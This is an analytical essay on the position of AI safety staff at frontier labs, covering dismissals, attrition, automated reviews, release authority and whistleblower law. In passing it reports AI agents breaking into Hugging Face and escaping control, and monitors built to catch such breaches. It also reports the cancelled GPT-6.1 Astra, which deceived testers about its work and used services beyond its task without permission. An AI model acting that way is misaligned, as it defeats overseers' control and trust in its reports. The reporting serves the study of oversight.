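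Both sides agree that Balesni shared material outside the company, Korbak talked to METR at length, and Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. They disagree about whether OpenAI had authorised this conduct and whether it was serious enough to justify dismissal. Written policies from the time and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things would help to settle this, but neither is public.

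One could reasonably argue that the stated reasons were a pretext. OpenAI dismissed two people who had investigated its most embarrassing incident, gave at least one of them nothing in writing and has not disclosed the details. But companies have ordinary reasons for silence after a dismissal, including privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. OpenAI praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas and endorsed all their recommendations. Praise is easy to give, so what the company did next about outside auditors matters more.

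OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with four embedded assessors, outside organizations with access inside the company to check its safety work. They include METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni helped to found. The assessors can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Korbak and colleagues had warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not. This weakens the theory that OpenAI fired them to shut outsiders out, though the company may still have wanted to control who spoke to those outsiders and about what.

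On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the case. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November. One question was whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but a lawyer quoted by Nolan doubts that the law protects disclosures to private organisations.

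The dispute resembles two earlier ones. Google accused Mitchell of taking confidential files, and in April 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, for leaking. Confidentiality rules are a particular risk for safety staff, who need to know about a company's most sensitive models and failures, and some of whom have to discuss these with outsiders. They therefore have more chances to break a rule by mistake than, say, an engineer who makes models faster. An employer could also use such a rule as a pretext to fire someone, and an outsider who sees only the company's statement can't tell which happened.

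### Do safety staff leave unusually often?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI had left. OpenAI was also losing staff in other departments at the time.

For comparison, the venture capital firm SignalFire published retention rates for several AI companies in 2025, based on employees' career profiles. At OpenAI, 67% of new employees were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta. If OpenAI's safety staff had left at the same steady rate as everyone else, a group of 30 would be expected to lose 30 × (1 − 0.67^(*t*/2)) people after *t* years.

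| Period | Expected leavers out of 30 | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 4 | About 15 |
| One year | 5 | About 15 |
| Two years | 10 | About 15 |

The departure rate for OpenAI's safety staff depends heavily on the period chosen. Most of the departures that made news took place between January and August 2024. If all the departures happened in those eight months, safety staff left at about four times the company's usual rate. If they were spread over two years, the rate was only one and a half times the usual. At the usual rate, OpenAI would have taken about three and a half years to lose half the group.

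Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shorter periods. If each of the 30 had decided independently, the probability of 15 or more leaving would be less than one in ten thousand over one year and about one in 25 over two. But colleagues don't decide independently. Two leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI closed their team, which gave everyone under them a reason to reconsider at the same time. It makes more sense to treat part of the departures as one event than as 15 separate decisions, and one event at one company is weak evidence about safety jobs in general.

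The estimate also relies on one person, who had left OpenAI and publicly criticised it, and on his judgment of who counted as working on this kind of safety. He followed an existing group and did not add people OpenAI hired later, so the number of safety staff may have fallen by much less than half. SignalFire's rate, by contrast, covers only employees in their first two years, and longer-serving staff may leave more or less often. The year was also unusual. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days, and according to Platformer, more business-minded directors then replaced most of the old board.

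Senior safety staff left or changed jobs especially often. The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 included five of the company's technical leaders. By April 2025, only two of them, the head of security and the chief scientist, still held the same or similar roles, according to Obsolete. John Schulman and Lilian Weng had left OpenAI, and Mądry had moved to work on reasoning. At the company's usual rate of departures, it would have been unsurprising for one of the five to leave. Five people are too few for a statistical test, but they were among the people best placed to warn the board.

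Public resignations have continued. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported several at OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Another Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face break-in and gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading, according to NPR. These cases show that some safety staff leave in protest, but the rate can't be calculated because neither company publishes how many stay. Anthropic recruits heavily among people worried about AI, yet it kept more of its new staff than the other companies SignalFire measured, which is weak evidence against the idea that safety work drives people out.

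The 2024 departures at OpenAI were probably well above the company's normal rate. No comparable evidence exists for other companies or later years.

### Layoffs, reorganisations and better offers

General layoffs explain some closures better than hostility to safety does. Musk cut about half of Twitter's workforce in November 2022, and many teams with nothing to do with ethics disappeared that week. Layoffs explain less at Microsoft, where 10,000 job cuts came to less than 5% of the workforce but included every remaining member of the Ethics and Society team. They explain why the team closed in early 2023, but companies cut the teams they think they can best do without, so the choice of this team reflects how much managers valued it compared with others.

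Companies more often describe closing a safety team as a reorganisation that puts safety staff closer to the product. The argument has some merit. A separate team may not learn of a new feature until it is nearly finished, when any objection means delay. An engineer who sits with the developers can suggest a different design in the first week and can see problems that nobody would have thought to report to another department.

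Moving safety specialists into product teams changes who they work for. Suppose five specialists join five teams. Each now has a manager whose success depends on shipping the product, and each is the only person on the team whose job is safety. They have no shared leader to take a complaint to the chief executive, and when one resigns, the product manager decides whether to hire another specialist or one more developer. The safety work may shrink even if every manager acts in good faith and makes sensible decisions for their own product.

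A good test of a reorganisation would be whether the people still do the same work a year later. For ordinary members of the teams at Meta and OpenAI, this is mostly unknown. Two heads of preparedness at OpenAI were moved, one to reasoning research and the other to healthcare. Both kept good jobs at the company, which suggests that a safety leader's employment can be quite secure even when the safety role is not. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the reassignment of Mądry, one of the two, was alarming because he had been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it describes a loss of influence that headcounts would not show.

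The third explanation, better offers, applies to some departures. Schulman went to Anthropic in August 2024, then in early 2025 to Thinking Machines, a new company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Weng also joined Thinking Machines. But competition for AI researchers affects capabilities staff at least as much as safety staff, and OpenAI's company-wide retention rate already reflects people leaving for more money. If safety staff left at a higher rate than the company as a whole, there must be another cause, unless rivals were particularly keen to hire safety specialists.

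Unhappy alignment researchers at OpenAI had an obvious place to go, because Anthropic offered similar research under leaders who had themselves left OpenAI over its direction. So many people probably wouldn't have left without both dissatisfaction and an alternative. Leike complained publicly about OpenAI's priorities before moving to Anthropic, and Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving. People who leave tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, but these two reasons were specific enough for former colleagues to dispute.

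Safety staff with a good reputation are therefore reasonably secure in their profession, though not in a particular job. The prominent people whose moves are on record found work quickly. People who are less well known or who need visa sponsorship have fewer choices, and there is very little on record about them.

### Automation of safety work

Until recently, companies that closed safety teams usually claimed that other employees would do the work. Meta has begun to automate some of this work. Its product teams had to pass a review of risks, such as harm to privacy or to children, before launching a new feature, and for years people did most of these reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill out a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and the requirements to meet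 before launch.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex questions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October Meta laid off more than 100 people who reviewed its products for risks, *The New York Times* reported. In a message to staff, Meta's compliance chief linked the cuts to the success of automated checks on routine decisions.

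The argument for Meta's change is that most reviews are repetitive. A trained reviewer adds little when a team moves a button, and a queue of such requests leaves less time for features that could do damage. Software also applies the same rule every time. But someone has to sort the routine cases from the hard ones, and under this system the first information comes from the people who want to launch. A developer who doesn't recognise a danger will leave it out of the questionnaire, where a human reviewer might have noticed the gap and asked another question.

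Automation also reduces the reviewer's bargaining power. While a launch has to wait for a person's approval, that person can insist on a change, and managers have to respond or appeal to someone more senior. If software decides instantly, nobody can delay the launch to get a change. The remaining experts see only the cases the system sends them, so whoever configures the system decides how much influence they have.

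Developers of large models are starting to automate the job of monitoring them. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the event. A warning that early would have given staff time to shut the agents down. But engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it should catch, and a replay of one break-in doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in a normal week. At least for now, people have to investigate those alarms and decide whether to interrupt an expensive training run.

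The effect of automation on safety jobs depends on the task. Reviewers who apply a settled checklist are the most exposed, as the cuts at Meta show. Evaluators who run the same attacks against each new model are also at risk, since Anthropic already hires engineers to automate such tests. Building automated tests and monitors creates other jobs, but laid-off reviewers may not have the skills for them. The safest tasks are probably anticipating dangers that nobody has listed yet and taking responsibility for stopping a launch. There have always been few such jobs, and they usually go to experienced people, many of whom learned to recognise problems by doing the routine reviews that companies are now automating.

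## Does the work of safety staff change what companies do?

Very few safety staff can stop a launch on their own authority. Most have to persuade the people who can, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they succeeded. A company that holds a model back after a bad test result may be acting on that result, or it may be short of computing power or nervous after a scandal. Safety staff can also have influence that outsiders don't see, such as when an engineer gets a fault fixed early and the model comes out on time.

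Nobody can observe what a company would have decided without its safety staff, so evidence of their influence has to come from the details of each decision. It helps to know whether the staff's finding came before the decision, whether the company's stated reasons match that finding, how much the decision cost the company, and whether something else would have forced the same choice.

### Who can stop a release

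METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' published safety frameworks. Common features include plans to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before protections are ready, and some internal and external oversight. The companies differ in who decides whether to halt.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

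Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Executives can also decide without the group, and it cannot block a decision by delaying. The executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, so members depend on the people whose launches they review to reappoint them. Only the board of directors can reverse the executives' decision.

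Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. The officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions. Before going ahead, the two must share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. On paper, the officer has a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is also a founder and the chief science officer, so he is responsible for making models more capable too. Anthropic has since loosened the policy. In February 2026, *Time* reported that the company had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

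The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve the safety case for a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. The company names three internal councils as examples but does not explain what happens if a council and the executives disagree. The Future of Life Institute also noted this gap in its index.

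| Framework | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Evaluators, other staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, under its general powers |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safety teams, through the safety case | A "governance body" | Not stated |

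At none of the three can an ordinary evaluator or red-teamer block a launch, so their influence depends heavily on where the thresholds lie.

Companies can also loosen the rules attached to a threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk, but that under its new framework it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model. OpenAI must also confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, an evaluator who wants to delay a release may now have to win an argument about the rival's model as well as OpenAI's own.

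### Where safety staff lost

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Research on large models requires computing power, so the team's share would affect how much work it could do.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of a fixed amount of capacity and OpenAI was growing very fast. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, its total over four years would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times the first year's capacity. If the pledge meant a fifth of the first year's capacity, the team would get 0.2/40, or 0.5% of the total. If it meant a fifth of the 2023 machines for all four years, the share would be 0.8/40, or 2%.

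The team apparently struggled to get even the computing power it had been promised. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. In the same statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), he complained that safety had come second to shiny products. TechCrunch reported, citing someone from the team, that OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised amount.

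Leike gave no figures. Ten months into the four-year pledge, an even schedule would have delivered about a fifth of the promised computing power, or roughly 4% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI had not promised an even schedule and could have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but it closed the team that month. Other researchers at OpenAI were probably short of computing power too, but the company had made a public promise to this team, so the shortage is a fairly clear case of decoupling.

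In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. By OpenAI's own account, published that May, some expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. It began withdrawing the update within days and later called the launch decision wrong.

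The testers were right, but they had only an impression to weigh against measurements. They may not have been safety staff in the strict sense. OpenAI's formal safety process would have helped them little, because its Preparedness Framework tracked only three capabilities, and flattery was not one of them. The company had moved persuasion out of the framework ten days earlier, to handle it elsewhere. The warning changed OpenAI's procedures, but only after users had shown that it was correct. The company then said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgment.

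Safety staff can also lose influence when they have too little time to find problems. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A tester with a week would have missed them, and executives would have approved the launch without having to overrule anyone.

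OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for existing tests. In its Preparedness Framework, the company explains that it needs evaluations that "scale" because it now releases models more often. It also plans slower "deep dives", some with human experts, to check whether the automated tests still work. But running existing tests faster doesn't give experts such as biologists time to devise new ones. The number of days spent testing is also an imperfect measure, since twenty people with good tools may learn more in a week than five people did in a month.

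### Where safety findings prevailed

OpenAI made several decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 that lost it time and money. The July break-in at Hugging Face and test results for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, both contributed to these decisions, and their effects are hard to separate.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in its Astra model. Critical capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development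 would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as OpenAI's framework required.

Evaluators probably caused this decision, since their results came first, OpenAI acted within a day, and it restricted the model they had tested. The written threshold also mattered, because it put a worrying score in a category that required action.

The wider slowdown is harder to attribute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release, and says that its largest planned run was still on hold. It gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons. OpenAI had stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet right after the break-in, before it had the Astra results, so an embarrassing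 incident was enough to prompt that step. The extra restrictions on Astra followed from the evaluations, but the training pause could have come from either the break-in or the evaluations.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its new controls, which it considered strict enough. It had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The revision was still under way on 18 August, when Constantin (2026) reported on it in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, and it released GPT-6 Astra the same month.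 The evaluators' finding led to stronger safeguards and a short delay.

OpenAI's new monitoring system gave some staff more direct power. Software monitors training and testing runs and pages the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In a release decision, by contrast, executives can go ahead despite unresolved doubts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This figure can't be compared directly with the Superalignment pledge, which was a share of a different total, but the company did pay for this safeguard.

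At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October and might have announced at a developer conference that same day. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. In internal testing, researchers had found that the model did not follow instructions closely enough, was more deceptive about what it had or hadn't done, and used outside services in ways that went beyond its task without asking permission.

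This is probably the best case for the influence of safety work at OpenAI. Safety staff found the problem before the company made its decision, the stated reasons match the finding, and the company gave up a launch that was only weeks away. But the account comes from an OpenAI executive, and the company also had commercial reasons to act. Customers would not want to pay for an assistant that ignores instructions and lies about the results, and after the Hugging Face incident, another escape would have been very expensive.

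In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking skill, which was valuable to customers but dangerous to everyone else. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

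Anthropic had a real finding to act on, and it gave up two months of general sales. It is less certain that the evaluators' work was decisive, because a restricted launch also attracts attention, pleases governments and spares a company from serving millions of users at once. Outsiders can't tell how much these benefits counted. Still, executives couldn't weigh the hacking ability until somebody had measured it, and without that measurement a general release in April would have been the obvious choice.

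Safety research has its most lasting effects when companies build it into their products. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. Leike's team at OpenAI later used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In that team's 2022 experiments, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Such an improvement gives companies a commercial reason to use the method, even if no safety framework requires it.

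That success changed what companies do far more than any delayed launch has. It also made AI products much more attractive, which probably sped up the race that many safety researchers worry about. The jailbreak defence that began with an Anthropic fellow is a clearer example of safety work changing what a company does, because blocking dangerous requests brings in little revenue and can annoy legitimate users. A written threshold again gave the company a reason to use the research.

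### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

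Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment" more than any single launch. Under this approach, the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. He used the Hugging Face break-in as an example. In an excerpt in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

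If each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure in 12 launches is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, even if each launch looked worth the risk on its own. A company can accept that risk and learn from its failures if the damage is small and easy to repair, but not if one failure could shut down hospitals.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, where one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. Two independent barriers that each fail 5% of the time will both fail in one case out of 400, which brings the risk over 12 launches down to about 3%. But the barriers will tend to fail together if the same rushed team designs the test and the monitor, or if a model learns to deceive both. Robinson seems to recognise this. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports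 that he also called for a new science of controlling autonomous systems and thought regulation alone would not be enough.

A defender of iterative deployment could argue that aviation became safe partly through the study of crashes, and that millions of users find faults no one in a laboratory would have thought of. GPT-4o's flattery is a partial example, since users made its seriousness obvious. This defence works best for harms a company can undo by withdrawing an update, and works badly for harms such as stolen credentials or a weapon someone has built.

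OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The events of August and September support the claim about pausing and holding back, but they also support Robinson, because OpenAI tightened security across its research clusters after its agents had broken into another company. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits his account less well, since researchers caught the problem before any customer used the model. Perhaps the earlier public failure had made OpenAI more careful by then.

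If Robinson is right, safety staff can influence every launch and still not make the company safe. They might get an extra filter added to one model and a week's delay for the next, but have no say in how often the company releases models. Robinson himself helped write the company's main safety rules, which is more influence than almost any safety employee has, and he left because he thought the company as a whole was still not careful enough.

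### Whose bargaining power is it?

Safety staff can have influence beyond their formal authority because executives need them. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and shape policy at OpenAI and other leading companies. The examples include the cancelled political donation, OpenAI's support for a transparency bill in Illinois and its last-minute backing for a California bill on independent audits. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns and kept working there. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

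Curi attributes this power to the scarcity of top machine-learning researchers. A company that loses several of them may fall behind its rivals, so executives have a reason to listen even if the argument doesn't convince them.

This kind of leverage comes from being able to build better models, so safety staff have it only to the extent that they can build them too. A senior alignment researcher who understands how to train large models is valuable to any rival. A company may have little to fear from the resignation of a programme manager, a policy specialist or an evaluator who runs biological tests, even if they are excellent at their jobs. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang in the same week that its president's decision about the donation became public. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign of the limits of dissent. Three disputed cases can't establish a rule, and OpenAI maintains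 that it fired them for misconduct, but the company evidently thought it could do without them.

Capabilities researchers don't always use their power for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and the board gave way. The board had the legal authority to remove him, and under today's framework it can also reverse a release decision, but it may be unable to use such powers when most employees object.

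The successes Curi lists concern bills, donations and a government contract, and in none of them did researchers stop a particular model. Executives also had other reasons to shift on regulation. Curi's sources cite the political backlash against AI and growing scrutiny of safety incidents, and say that companies that see some regulation as inevitable would rather shape it than fight it. Researchers may have changed the timing and details of the shift more than its direction.

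Safety staff may still benefit from their colleagues' bargaining power if those colleagues know what the tests found. If executives reject an evaluator's warning, the evaluator may have little leverage over them, but a leading model builder who takes the same warning seriously has much more. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

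## What can safety staff say, and what protects them if they object?

Company rules usually allow an evaluator to share a worrying test result with a colleague, but an evaluator who shares it outside the company can lose their job. The law protects only some of the people who do this.

### What employees sign

AI companies, like most technology firms, make their staff promise to keep internal information secret. They have good reasons, since a leaked test result might describe an unfixed flaw or show a terrorist which questions to ask a model. But a promise that covers all internal information also covers results that could harm only the company's reputation.

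Staff can't always tell in advance which documents their employer will treat as secret. OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 was a leak, according to *OpenAI #8*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Six months earlier, Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. Mowshowitz also relays Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI said it fired him rather than warning him because of a separate memo about the company's security.

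Companies also review researchers' papers before release, partly to keep out dangerous details and trade secrets. Managers can use this review to hold back a paper because it is awkward for the company, and the author may not be free to tell outsiders why it never appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, with a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by then and was a critic of the company, but Miles Brundage also mentioned limits on publishing when he resigned from it.

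A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. It goes further than a confidentiality clause because it covers opinions and public facts. For example, it forbids a former employee to call the company reckless on the strength of newspaper reports, which a promise of secrecy alone would allow.

These promises have force because employees could lose shares. Researchers receive much of their pay as equity, which vests (becomes theirs) in stages. If a $2 million grant vests evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after 18 months keeps 18/48 of it, or $750,000, and gives up $1.25 million. Unvested shares discourage people from resigning or risking dismissal. If the company can also take back vested shares, it can put pressure on people who left years ago.

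### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, in the week that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticizing it (main passage quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

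Sam Altman responded the next day. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he denied ever using the provision and said he had been unaware of it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai".

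Piper's second story made this harder to accept. She had obtained company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. In two cases she examined, the departing employee had seven days to sign. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, since chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely. He also said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares. No one has shown otherwise, but the threat of losing shares could still persuade people to sign and stay quiet.

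Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes a message in which OpenAI promised former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, but not those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. They all still had to keep the company's secrets, so a released evaluator could say that OpenAI tested its models badly but couldn't publish the test results that might prove it.

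### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they cover illegal acts, while many of the risks the signers feared were not yet regulated.

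The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement should forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company should not punish such criticism by holding back vested equity.
2. Staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company should let current and former staff criticise it openly over risks, as long as they protect trade secrets.
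4. The company should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The fourth is the controversial one because it would let employees decide what the public should know if they think the other channels have failed.

One argument against letting individual staff decide to publish what they know is that the risk of a mistaken disclosure grows with the number of people who could make it. Suppose 30 people know a dangerous secret, and each has a 3% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it would do more good than harm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters most for information that nobody can take back, such as a method for getting past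 a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Disclosure could also leave safety staff less informed and less useful, because product teams may stop inviting them to meetings if they expect to read about the discussion later.

The signatories had anticipated some of this objection. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. But if staff stay silent, a few executives who gain from the launch decide to keep the public uninformed, and they can be wrong too. The objection justifies limits on what one person may publish, but it is a much weaker argument against confidential reports to a regulator, who can check a claim before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers have made roughly this distinction.

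### Three sets of whistleblower rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first American law with whistleblower protections written for AI developers' staff. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of its AI Act. A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still a proposal.

| Rules | Who gets protection | For which disclosures | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
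|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules | State attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, trainees, suppliers' staff, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel or a public authority; the public under strict conditions | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
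| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees; also contractors in the version for the defence bill | Breaches of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal authorities, Congress or people inside the company | Not law |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the California act, which applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a contract to prevent one. The employee needs "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right about it.

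Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

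Many safety complaints fall outside California's definition of catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI denied any connection and said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, a product that harms children one at a time would not meet the definition.

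The definition of a covered employee is narrow too. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities and engineers who build safeguards against weapons misuse easily fit it, but a responsible AI practitioner who audits a hiring tool for bias probably doesn't. Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53, but not warnings about a danger when no law has been broken.

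The act has some useful features for the people it covers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights a step forward, but is critical of the protections overall. In practice, the channel may not keep people anonymous. If only six people have seen a test result, a report describing it probably came from one of them.

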